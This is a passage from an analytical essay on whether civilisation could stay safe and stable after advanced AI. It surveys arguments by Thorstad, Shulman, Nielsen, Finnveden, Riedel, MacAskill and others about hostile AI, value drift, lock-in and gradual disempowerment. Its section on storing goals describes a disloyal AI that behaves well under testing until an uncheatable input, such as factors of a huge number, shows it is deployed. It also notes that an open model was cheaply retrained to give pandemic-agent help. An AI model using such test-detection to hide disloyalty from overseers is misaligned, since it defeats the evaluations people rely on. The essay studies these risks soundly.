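A complete merger of minds would remove more dangers than a singleton that governed separate people. If only one person existed, people could not go to war with each other, and nobody could secretly build a bomb that the rest opposed. But nearly everyone would have to join, because anyone who refused could still build a bomb.

Merging would not prevent mistakes, which can happen without any hostility. In 1954, American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, and at most 8 million. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had calculated that an explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If they had been wrong, everyone would have died. A merged mind could have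 separate parts of itself check such a calculation, but parts with the same memories and habits of thought would probably make the same mistake.

External dangers, such as asteroid impacts, would remain too. Sharing thoughts would not in itself make an impact less likely. A merged mind might organise a better defence, but a competent government might also do so.

A merged mind would also bring a danger that separate people do not face as a group, because one breakdown could end everything. Someone who lives to 83 has to get through about a thousand months without a fatal crisis. A merged mind with the power to destroy itself would have to do the same for much longer. To have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a monthly risk of fatal breakdown below about one in 1.2 million.

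Governments protect themselves against passing moods by making major decisions slowly. A merged mind could similarly refuse to take any irreversible step until it had wanted to for ten years. This would stop it from acting on an impulse, but would help much less against a change of values that lasted longer than the delay, or a fault that disabled the rule.

### Thorstad's limit on unity

Ord includes unity among the virtues he hopes humanity will acquire as it grows wiser. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that unity could not reduce existential risk nearly enough. A country with 5 per cent of the world's population bears about 5 per cent of the loss if everyone dies. If it united with the rest of the world, its government would be responsible for at most twenty times as many people. Reducing existential risk would then matter at most twenty times as much to that government, but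 the argument from wisdom works only if risk falls by a factor of 2,000.

Only India and China have at least 5 per cent of the world's population, though Thorstad writes that many nations do. The United States has about 4 per cent, so its factor would be about 24. Small countries would have much larger factors, but their governments control much less of what happens.

The more serious difficulty is that a twentyfold increase in the incentive to reduce risk need not reduce risk twentyfold. If the world consisted of twenty equal countries, and a defence against engineered viruses cost 10 and was worth 100 to the world, each country would gain only 5 from it, so none would pay for it alone. A single government would gain the full 100 and build it. If the defence stopped 99.9 per cent of attacks, the risk from them would fall a thousandfold. If no defence existed, even a much stronger incentive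 might achieve nothing. Thorstad's limit applies to how much a united humanity would care about safety, whereas Bostrom's argument is mostly about what it would be able to do.

Thorstad does not test the version of the argument that matters most here, in which AI puts civilisation under one entity able to manage existential risks. He explains in a footnote that this argument depends on conceptual and empirical questions that are hard to address in a single paper. In the 2022 version of his paper, he also limits his conclusion to arguments "which do not appeal to AI".

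He has since challenged the idea of a singularity, including in an interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. If no singularity is coming, AI is much less likely to unite the world under a single entity soon. But that would not show whether people would be safe under such an entity if one arose.

Anyone who thinks people would be safe under a single entity has to explain why it would hardly ever fail. A later existential risk of 0.01 per cent per century would have to cover all dangers together, including the entity's own mistakes, so the singleton with a 0.5 per cent chance of failure per century would be fifty times too dangerous. Experience could not establish such reliability in time, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 30,000 centuries without a failure. The evidence would have to come from understanding how the entity worked, and people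 would need it before they gave up the power to replace the entity.

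## Whether advanced technology would protect the survivors

Most of Shulman's reasons for expecting a safe future do not depend on who governs it. He thinks wealth and technology would protect people from so many kinds of danger that hardly anything could end civilisation. Asked how low the risk would be, he suggested about one in a million per century. If the risk stayed at that level, civilisation would have an even chance of surviving for about 69 million years.

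Six of his seven reasons describe a protection of this kind. The seventh, that technology makes policies stable, depends on whether values and governments would stay the same. The six protections mostly address different threats, so one cannot replace another. A perfect defence against viruses would not protect against hostile AI, and the total risk is always at least as high as the largest remaining risk.

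### Disasters, disease and famine

Shulman expects people to become immune to natural disasters. A rich civilisation could push an asteroid off course, or store enough food to survive a volcanic eruption that dimmed the sun for years. Immunity would hardly change the danger today, since natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total. But it would matter later, because Ord's natural risk of one in 10,000 per century would alone be a hundred times Shulman's figure.

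Some of these defences are themselves dangerous. *High risk, low reward* points out that machines that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Ord and others therefore think researching them is a bad idea. If a civilisation-ending asteroid would arrive naturally once in a hundred million years, the natural risk is one in a million per century. The machines would add more risk than they removed if the chance of someone using them to cause such an impact was higher than that.

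Other natural dangers may be impossible to prevent. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the example of gamma-ray bursts, which are intense flashes of radiation from dying or colliding stars. The radiation travels at the speed of light, so people could not see a burst coming and would need shelters or distant settlements already in place.

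Shulman relies on cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation to protect against engineered diseases. An air filter or an ultraviolet lamp works on new germs as well as old ones, and it doesn't have to be perfect. If a virus spread like measles, each infected person would normally infect 15 others. If filters and lamps prevented 90 per cent of these infections, each case would still lead to 1.5 more and the epidemic would grow. If they prevented 95 per cent, each case would lead to 0.75 more, and an outbreak that started with one person would end after about four cases on average. At that rate, an attacker who infected a million people at once would cause only about four million cases.

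Strong protection against germs might be affordable. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) credits Shulman with noticing that laboratory space with such protection costs roughly as much as property in San Francisco, around $1,000 a square foot. Nielsen compares this defence to fire safety. Fire cost the United States more than $300 billion in 2014, and most of that went on protection. People made themselves safer from fire by changing the materials in their buildings and learning to detect fires early, not by making matches safe.

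Filters and lamps would be much less useful against mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk from 2025, Nielsen reports that some scientists think immune systems would not recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through the biosphere and cause a mass extinction. Ultraviolet light should still kill them, but filters can't protect every field and forest, so people would also have to grow their food in sealed buildings.

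Shulman also expects technology to save countries that stay out of a nuclear war. Climate models predict that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause a nuclear winter, in which harvests would fail around the world. Nobody has observed one, and researchers disagree about how severe it would be. A country that could make food without sunlight would not starve. If factories turned electricity into food with 10 per cent efficiency, feeding eight billion people would take more than twice the electricity the world now produces, but an economy a thousand times larger could easily supply that.

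A supply of food would not help the countries at war, and it might not help neutral ones if weapons became more destructive. In 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed hydrogen bombs salted with cobalt and calculated that a small number could make the whole world uninhabitable. Nielsen doubts that they would be so destructive, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has built one. But food would not protect people from a weapon that worked as Szilard expected.

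Local production would help survivors recover from a disaster. Industry is hard to rebuild today because each part depends on many others, often in distant countries. Shulman expects manufacturing to become more like copying software, with small supply chains that can regrow. If one region kept a thousandth of the world's industry and could double it every year, it would replace the rest in ten years. But a workshop that can make nearly anything from a stored design can also make weapons, unless someone controls which designs it accepts.

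### Settlements in space

A settlement on another planet would survive an asteroid or an eruption that killed everyone on Earth. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković defends expansion against Torres, who warned of war and suffering in space. Ćirković thinks people may take such warnings too seriously and so delay or prevent a flourishing future.

Thorstad accepts that space settlements would greatly reduce natural risk, but objects that most of the danger comes from people. In *High risk, low reward*, he asks why a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would be unable to deal with a few colonists on Mars. People who had made a virus that killed everyone on Earth could probably get it to other planets too. Settlements around distant stars might have years to prepare, but Thorstad thinks they won't exist for many millennia, so they could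 not end the time of perils soon. Until then, the survivors of a singularity would have to stay alive without that protection.

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) replies that some settlements would cut themselves off. A hostile AI could spread by radio only if somebody received the signal, and groups that left the Earth for religious or moral reasons might refuse all contact. Some would have their own superintelligence to help them do so. Distance would also make war harder and give people less to fight about, just as Bolivia and Bhutan have little reason to fight each other. Only a few settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

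One commenter on Rendall's essay replies that a hostile AI could send a killer probe instead of a message. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and colonies would be more fragile than the Earth. Rendall thinks that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, but it might want their raw materials. If an AI had an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying each of ten settlements, its chance of destroying all ten would be only about 11 per cent. If the fate of all ten depended instead on whether the AI wanted the whole solar system, and there was an 80 per cent chance that it did, its chance of destroying them all would be 80 per cent.

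Rendall also suggests that some settlements might survive by giving up modern technology. That could work only on a planet much more like the Earth than any other in the solar system, because people elsewhere would need advanced machines just to breathe, and might depend on the Earth for parts. But a colony would still add some safety if it could last through a temporary disaster and then send people back, even if it could not survive alone forever.

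Spreading further might increase the danger. JordanStone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that some catastrophes could destroy an entire galactic civilisation. Candidates include self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. If people settled 100 million star systems, and each had a one in a billion chance per century of starting such a catastrophe, the total chance would be almost 10 per cent per century. The argument holds only if at least one of these catastrophes is possible and could not be stopped. Otherwise, a civilisation spread that widely would be extremely hard to destroy.

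A comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* replies that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could escape any single catastrophe. But a catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light would eventually catch anything slower. A probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed with a head start of one light year would be caught after a hundred years. Still, the expansion of the universe could separate settlements permanently. Astronomers have found that this expansion is speeding up, and if that continues, light from some distant galaxies will never reach the Milky Way. According to the comment, the Milky Way and its neighbours should be completely cut off in 100 to 150 billion years. To be cut off much sooner, settlers would have to travel billions of light years.

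### Aligned AI against hostile AI

Aligned AI is the most general protection on Shulman's list, since it might help against all the other dangers. He argues that a superintelligence that appeared today could multiply explosively, because the solar system has enough energy and matter for trillions of AI systems per living person and almost all of it is unused. But once aligned systems had claimed those resources, a hostile newcomer would have little room to grow and would face an enormous number of AI police.

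Another participant in the discussion asked how aligned AI could stop more than 99.9 per cent of such attacks, and suggested that the attacks might add an extinction risk of 1 to 5 per cent per century. That is at least ten thousand times Shulman's figure for all dangers combined.

Superior numbers offer less protection against an attacker who only has to release a weapon than against one who has to win a fight. A trillion police could overpower one hostile system, but they could not call back a virus it had already released. They would have to find the system before it acted, which would probably mean watching every powerful computer. Bernard asks what freedoms people would have to give up for this security, and when the loss would become unacceptable.

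If the police were copies of one another, a single flaw could also turn them all hostile, and their numbers would then add to the danger. Shulman's argument is strong when only one system goes rogue, but it assumes that nearly all the others are trustworthy and will stay that way.

### Whether defence can keep up with attack

Even AI that did exactly what its users asked could make the world more dangerous. Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature always has both good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and modern materials, and also helped physicists build nuclear weapons. Researchers who want to use viruses to deliver gene therapy have to learn how a virus spreads and avoids the immune system, and someone making a biological weapon needs the same knowledge.

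A superintelligence that understood biology well enough to cure diseases would also know how to cause them. Its developers could train it to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen thinks such safeguards will not last. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to give far more help with making pandemic agents. The makers of Evo 2, an openly available AI model of biology, trained it without data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Nielsen expects that anyone could add the data back, and medical researchers would have good reasons to do so.

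Armies, companies and people who oppose any limits on knowledge would also build unrestricted systems, and a single group with bad intentions could misuse them. In the 1990s, leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 members, tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give groups like this the competence they have lacked. He concludes that much alignment work could be counterproductive, because making AI more useful speeds up the arrival of dangerous knowledge without making the world able to withstand it.

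Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, and that superintelligence would help them do so again. He agrees that this will often work. But if AI finds new threats ten or a hundred times faster, defences that need new laws or buildings may arrive too late.

Nielsen's evidence comes from a world in which many developers compete and almost anyone can alter an open model, whereas Shulman imagines one in which trustworthy AI already runs nearly all the weapons and most of the economy. In Shulman's world, a cult that removed a model's safeguards would still need materials and equipment, and the police might notice it acquiring them. Nielsen and Shulman therefore disagree largely about whether someone could cause a catastrophe with means too cheap and ordinary to attract attention. Nobody knows whether this is possible,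 and the answer may differ between viruses and bombs.

In a comment on his essay, Rendall notes that most international relations scholars who find the idea of a balance between attack and defence useful think it tends to favour defence. This offers some reassurance about wars of conquest, but it is much weaker evidence that defence would succeed against attackers who want only to destroy, because they do not have to hold territory afterwards.

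Even if a defence against each new weapon were eventually developed, civilisation could be in danger until it was ready. If a new weapon appeared every ten years, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation before the defence was ready, the risk would be about 1 per cent per century. That risk would fall towards zero only if dangerous inventions became rarer or defences arrived sooner.

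Nielsen argues that the number of possible technologies grows so quickly with their complexity that nobody will ever invent most of them, so inventions might not run out even as technology approaches the limits of physics. Many of the uninvented technologies would presumably be harmless variations on older devices, so new weapons will not necessarily keep appearing forever. But with so many possible technologies, it is unlikely that anyone could check them all and declare the danger over.

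### Dangers that could remain

Some threats would still exist after a singularity, and others might first appear then. There is much more evidence for some of these threats than for others.

| Danger | What is established | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| War between advanced powers | States fight wars, and nine of them have nuclear weapons | Future weapons could kill everyone, including people in space |
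| Vacuum decay | Physicists have measured the particle masses that enter the calculation | Empty space is not in its most stable state, and a machine could trigger its decay |
| Strange matter | Strange quarks exist | Matter made partly of them could be stable and convert ordinary matter |
| Hostile extraterrestrials | Other stars have planets, but nobody has found life on them | Dangerous civilisations exist close enough to reach humanity |
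| Stronger AI systems | Developers use AI to help build more capable AI | Each new system brings a fresh danger of losing control |
| End of a simulation | Nothing | The world is a computer simulation that its makers could switch off |

War could threaten the survivors even without new physics. The 81 years without the use of a nuclear weapon in war are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the chance of such use had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would still have been 44 per cent. At the same yearly rate, the chance of avoiding it for a thousand years would be about one in 23,000. A single use would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, but advanced powers might have much worse weapons.

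Vacuum decay would be possible if the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, were not in its lowest-energy state. A bubble of lower-energy space could then form and expand at almost the speed of light, destroying the atoms in its path. The measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that the field may not be in its lowest-energy state, if present theories hold at energies far higher than anyone has tested. The same calculations predict that decay would take vastly longer than the age of the universe on average, so the natural risk per century is negligible.

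There is strong evidence that existing particle accelerators cannot start the process, because cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than any of these accelerators can produce. This evidence would not apply to a machine that created conditions found nowhere in nature. Once the bubble had formed, neither settlements elsewhere in the galaxy nor AI police would help, so the only protection would be to prevent the experiment.

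Shulman's figure of one in a million per century is roughly how often he expects encounters with alien civilisations. He explicitly excludes divine intervention and the possibility that we live in a simulation that could end. Bernard points out that aliens could be friendly and speed up human progress, or share our values closely enough that it would be less of a loss if they replaced us. Because no one has observed aliens, any estimate of the danger from them is little more than a guess.

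Creating stronger AI systems may be a more serious problem. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen argues that civilisation has to solve the alignment problem "over and over again". Even superintelligent machines that had replaced humanity would have to worry that their successors might turn against them. If a new generation of systems arrived every year, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the risk would be almost 10 per cent per century. To keep the risk to 0.01 per cent per century, each generation's chance of failure would have to be about one in a million.

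The risk might fall over time, because each generation of aligned AI could help make the next one safe. If the first transition had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and each later one had half the risk of the one before, civilisation would have about an 81 per cent chance of getting through them all. But each more capable AI would also have a more capable successor to make safe. Greater intelligence would not by itself remove the danger unless the ability to check new systems improved faster than the systems became harder to check.

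### How the assumptions multiply

Bernard lists 18 premises that may be necessary for the AI version of the time of perils to make reducing existential risk overwhelmingly valuable. Six concern the danger now, including whether developers will build AI that seeks power and whether it could permanently disempower humanity. Another six are about ethics or the quality of future lives. The remaining six bear on whether the survivors of a singularity would be safe.

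| Premise | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| Aligned AI can solve other existential risks | Some weapons or natural disasters are beyond any defence |
| It also removes the danger from misaligned AI | A hostile system finds a way to attack first |
| It stays aligned indefinitely | Its goals drift or somebody corrupts them |
| No bad actor ever controls obedient AI | A terrorist group or a ruthless ruler gets hold of it |
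| There are no unknown dangers | A new technology destroys civilisation before anyone understands it |
| Humanity does not meet aliens | A hostile civilisation arrives |

If the premises are independent and all of them have to be true, their probabilities multiply.

| Probability of each premise | All six are true | All 18 are true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.00038% |
| 75% | 18% | 0.56% |
| 90% | 53% | 15% |

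Someone could therefore think that each of the six is three times as likely to be true as false, and still think that the survivors would probably not be safe. Bernard does the calculation for all 18 at 25, 50 and 75 per cent. (His result for 25 per cent is a hundred times too high, but it would be negligible either way.)

These numbers are illustrations, and Bernard warns against taking them seriously as estimates. Almost any prediction looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps and gives each a middling probability. The premises are also related. AI powerful enough to solve every other existential risk would probably be good at stopping misaligned AI too. Each premise's probability should therefore be estimated as if the earlier ones were true. Suppose the first of the five premises about AI and unknown dangers has a probability of 75 per cent, and each of the other four has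 a probability of 95 per cent if the ones before it are true. The probability that all five are true would then be 61 per cent, compared with 24 per cent if they were independent at 75 per cent each.

Some of the premises may also be stronger than safety requires. For example, humanity could meet friendly aliens, or a terrorist group could control one obedient AI system and fail to do much damage with it. But keeping later risk very low leaves little room for exceptions. An aligned AI that stopped 99 per cent of existential threats might still let through enough to end civilisation within a few thousand years.

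In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, his second reply to Thorstad, Rendall suggests that a benign superintelligent singleton, space settlement or some unforeseen development might secure humanity's survival for good, and he considers a probability of 5 or 10 per cent reasonable. This figure appears to include the chance of surviving the transition. If humanity had an even chance of surviving a singularity, a 10 per cent overall chance of lasting safety would mean a 20 per cent chance for the survivors.

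Unlike extra premises, which lower the probability of safety, alternative routes to safety raise it. Three independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each would give about a 27 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But a development counts as a separate route only if it would deal with every serious danger on its own. A benign superintelligence might do that, but space settlement would not if a hostile AI could reach the settlements.

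## Whether AI could keep a civilisation stable for millions of years

If lasting safety relies on aligned AI, the AI must stay aligned, and its rules must stay in force, for as long as civilisation lasts. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build institutions that faithfully pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so the argument does not need superintelligence.

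This claim is about what people could do, not whether they would want to. The goal could be to protect democracy, ban certain weapons or make everyone revere a particular religion.

A feature of civilisation, such as its values or government, is locked in if it is very likely to persist for a very long time. Ord defines lock-in by whether anyone could still change the feature. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it by how likely a change is, because a ruler might have the power to change the laws but be certain never to want to. They imagine an observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and knows how often such a feature survives.

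### Why governments have not lasted

Past collapses seem to be evidence against any institution lasting millions of years. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the causes of such collapses could disappear. Foreign powers could not invade a government that ruled the whole world. Leaders have always died and left power to people with different views, but an AI system does not age. New technologies have also changed what people believe; the printing press, for example, helped to spread Protestantism. This source of change would end if people had already made every major invention.

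Rebellion is the other cause on the list. A coup usually succeeds because soldiers and police join it or stand aside. If loyal AI systems replaced them, nobody with the power to help a coup would want to.

It is unclear how much each cause has mattered. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would have held power for only about four more years if nobody aged, so immortal rulers alone would not bring much stability. The argument holds only if all the causes disappear together, and foreign rivals disappear only if one power or a firm alliance comes to dominate the world.

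### Storing a goal without errors

A lasting institution also needs an accurate record of its purpose. Writing is a poor record because, as with the Bible, nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they would have thought about a technology they never imagined. But if people could store a whole mind, either an emulation of a human or an AI system that had spent years discussing the purpose with the founders, later generations could start it up and ask it.

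Digital error correction could keep that mind from decaying. Computers store data as bits, each a 0 or a 1. Suppose every copy of a bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in a year, and once a year a machine compares the copies and resets any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, the result is wrong only if at least two flip in the same year. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about one in 3,400. More copies make an error much less likely.

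| Copies of each bit | Chance of a wrong majority in one year | Chance of at least one wrong majority in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | practically certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | practically certain |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 1 in 2,300 |
| 21 | 1 in 31 million billion | 1 in 31 billion |

Repairing the copies every year matters as much as the number of copies. If nobody compared the 21 copies for a century, so many would flip that the majority would have a 27 per cent chance of being wrong.

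If storing a mind took a million billion bits, 21 copies would still leave about 32,000 wrong bits after a million years. With 41 copies, the chance of even one wrong bit would be about one in 4.5 billion. Error-correcting codes need far less storage than simple copying.

As with Eubanks's hard drives, this works only if the copies fail independently. If a faulty software update had a one in a million chance each year of corrupting most of them at once, the chance of this happening at least once in a million years would be 63 per cent, whether there were 21 copies or 41. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would spread the copies across the Earth and eventually across space, but a faulty update could still reach every site. The machine that compares the copies would need similar protection, since it could spread its own errors to all of them.

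### What error correction cannot fix

Error correction preserves whatever people stored, including their mistakes. If the founders left a loophole in a ban on weapons, a perfect copy would have the same loophole a million years later.

Storing a goal exactly also does not settle how to apply it to a new case. Suppose the founders stored the rule that every adult has one vote, and centuries later somebody makes a million copies of themselves. The rule is intact, but it does not determine whether the copies get a million votes or share one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest starting up the stored mind, explaining the situation and asking it to judge. The mind would have had no time to drift from its original values, but it would have to learn a lot about the new world before answering, and how somebody explained that world might influence its verdict.

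They would therefore start many copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them compare conclusions. If the verdict depended on the order, that would suggest something irrelevant was influencing it. Voting would also remove random mistakes, but make a shared bias worse. If each copy had a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of 101 independent copies would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

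Learning can change an AI system's goals even when every calculation is correct. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and beliefs about the world, so new experiences can alter them, and the same may be true of AGI. For example, a system told to protect "persons" might learn so much about minds that its old idea of a person no longer made sense, leaving its goal without a clear meaning.

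An institution could limit such changes by frequently resetting its AI systems to an earlier, tested state, as Shulman proposed for emulations. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had to learn a lot. However, testing could miss a disloyal system that behaved well until someone showed it the factors of a number too large for the testers to factorise. The system could check the factors by multiplying them, and correct factors would show that it was not being tested. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose supervising a system whenever it receives an input the testers could not have produced, and examining its internal calculations for hidden intentions.

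An institution that still feared change could forbid the ideas that caused it. Even incoherent values might last if nobody could do the philosophy that would expose the incoherence. At the extreme, the institution could stop all technological and social change so that no new cases arose. But a civilisation that stopped developing before it could leave the Earth would die when the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, probably within one or two billion years.

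Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storing goals and preventing outside disruption solid. They are less sure that AI would stay loyal, because they cannot show that they have found every possible source of drift. They still think a society could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years if aliens did not interfere. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since complete stagnation would be enough.

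### The cost of preventing disruption

AI could prevent disruption only if the institution were already much stronger than everyone else, which *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. Such an institution could assign a loyal AI system to watch each person, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think far less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

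Their figures give a rough cost for the extreme version. In 2022, eight advanced AI chips cost about $10 an hour to rent and could probably do at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. Renting eight for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If that continued, the cost would fall a thousandfold in 12 to 39 years, to less than 1 per cent of 2022 world output. The fall may slow because chips are approaching physical limits, and enough computing power does not guarantee a competent guard. Still, cost alone is unlikely to make such surveillance impossible.

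An AI guard might also fail to recognise the purpose of a more capable AI's actions, so the institution might have to ban any AI better than its own. It would then depend on the ban never failing. The institution could probably survive most natural disasters, however. For instance, volcanic dust that blocked sunlight for years would not harm AI systems that ran on nuclear power.

### How early choices could last

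An effect can last without one institution controlling everything. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers events that could easily have gone another way and whose effects last for a large part of civilisation's existence. He describes seven mechanisms that could make such effects likely. The first four in this table give people more control over the future, and the other three remove things that might upset their plans.

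| Mechanism | How it could make early choices last |
|---|---|
| AGI-based institutions | AI systems enforce a constitution and consult a stored copy of the original AI about its meaning |
| Immortality | The people or AI systems that hold power never have to hand it over |
| Designed beings | Those in power choose the values of the next generation |
| Self-modification | People make some of their own beliefs or loyalties impossible to change |
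| Extreme technological advancement | Few inventions, natural disasters or mistakes are left to disturb the existing order |
| Global concentration of power | No outside competitor puts pressure on those in charge |
| Defence-dominance | Every power can hold its territory, so the first division of territory lasts |

Space settlement could bring about the last of these. If settlers could easily defend a star system, whoever claimed it first might keep it for ever. MacAskill calculates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, so settlers could start claiming them soon after an intelligence explosion.

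A government could last a million years without planning that far ahead at the start. It might secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period were twice as long as the last, 17 of them would total more than a million years. With a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, the government would have about a 17 per cent chance of surviving all 17. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved each period, its chance of lasting for ever would be about 81 per cent.

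MacAskill is not certain that any of this will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. If the future were equally likely to be wonderful or worthless, events that changed the odds to 79 to 21 in either direction would reduce the variance by about a third. This would make the century extraordinarily important but leave much undecided, so his estimate supports lasting stability much less strongly than his list of mechanisms might suggest.

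### Whether competition would prevent stability

The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) calls his own treatment of such lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could remove death, disorder and natural disasters as sources of change, but he is much less sure that it could remove competition between societies. A government with complete control at home could still face an attack from abroad.

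Karnofsky suggests that competition might end because one developer gains an unbeatable lead, the great powers agree to divide up the galaxy, or space settlements turn out to be easy to defend. If competition continued, he thinks the future might still be predictable in one respect, because the most productive and aggressive minds would tend to take over. He also describes another possibility, in which people deliberately protect freedom and variety, and the future stays open.

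Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change. Software does not age either, yet programmers have to keep changing it, and it tends to decay until it no longer works.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have a partial answer. Much software stops working because the machines and programs around it change, and an institution could avoid this by keeping its surroundings fixed, but only if it didn't have to keep up with rivals. Hanson also doubts that one AI developer would suddenly overtake the rest of the world. This makes the claim that a dominant institution could stay dominant less relevant to what will happen, though it doesn't refute it.

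Competition could also change a civilisation without war, if minds that only copied themselves came to outnumber the rest. Bostrom (2004) argues in *The future of human evolution* that under certain conditions only a worldwide policy could prevent such outcomes. If one mind in a million cared only about copying itself, and such minds multiplied 1 per cent faster each year than the others, they would be the majority after about 1,400 years. With an advantage of only 0.1 per cent, they would take about 14,000 years, which is still very short compared with millions of years.

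Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers three possible remedies for the pressure to adopt practices that bring a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. A world government could ban these practices, or separate powers could agree to ban them. Alternatively, defence could become so strong that each community could ignore what its rivals were doing.

If none of these three conditions held, it is hard to see what would keep competition from shaping the future. If each had a 50 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it had failed, the chance that none held would be 12.5 per cent. For that to fall below 1 per cent, each condition would need about a 79 per cent chance of holding.

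Assadi gives the historical example of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win territorial conflicts. Most people would probably not have chosen this outcome. Modern societies seem to have more choice. Many restrict nuclear power, for example, even where it might make them more competitive. But Assadi suggests that this freedom may be temporary, a result of technology now changing too quickly for the most successful way of life to outcompete the others.

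MacAskill expects civilisation to become more stable once major inventions stop. Assadi's argument implies that this would also give competition time to eliminate every alternative. Both could be right, because the resulting world might be extremely stable, but its stability would not protect what people value now.

### Losing influence without a disaster

People could also lose control of a civilisation that never collapsed. In 2025, several AI researchers called this "gradual disempowerment". They argued that governments and economies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI could do these jobs better and more cheaply, those in charge would have less reason to care what people wanted.

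No single step would have to look like a disaster, and the AI systems might do exactly what their owners asked at every stage. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. A government collects most of its taxes from companies that employ hardly anyone, then automates its police to save money. People can still vote and protest, but they can no longer strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fire on a crowd, so they may have no bargaining power left by the time they object.

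Human soldiers and officials could be removed in this way without anyone planning a lasting regime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe their removal as a way to prevent coups. This outcome is not inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, and its government still answers to voters even though it needs their taxes less than most governments do. But it still needs its people for nearly everything else. Norway's example suggests people should secure their rights while others still depend on them, but it gives less reason to expect those rights to survive complete automation.

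Gradual disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe if people could never regain their influence and the future were much worse as a result. It is easy to miss when estimating later risk, because there may be no single event to assign a probability to.

### Permanence of a bad order

Terrible governments have fallen to the same kinds of events as other governments. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule, and Stalin's death was followed by a less murderous regime. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could fill the army, the police and the Politburo with AI copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely.

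A permanent dictatorship might not look oppressive. MacAskill thinks its rulers could design later generations to support it, and would then not need to spy on them. It would still be an existential catastrophe, and the same stability that protected people from extinction would make it permanent.

Even well-meaning founders could make a bad order permanent, because they could be wrong in ways nobody alive can detect. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill gave this as a reason not to aim for any particular utopia.

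Waiting before making anything permanent could help, but only if existential risk were low during the wait. Suppose a civilisation that made its values permanent today would have a 30 per cent chance of choosing bad ones, and a thousand years of thought would reduce this to 10 per cent. If existential risk were 1 per cent per century, waiting would raise the chance of a good outcome from 70 to 81 per cent. If the risk were 5 per cent per century, waiting would lower the chance to 54 per cent.

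This is a good reason for the order of events Ord proposes in *The Precipice*. He wants humanity to first reach existential security, a lasting condition in which existential risk is negligible. People would then have time for a "long reflection" about what kind of future they want before doing anything irreversible. Existential security differs from a lock-in of values because it would make safety permanent while leaving most other choices open.

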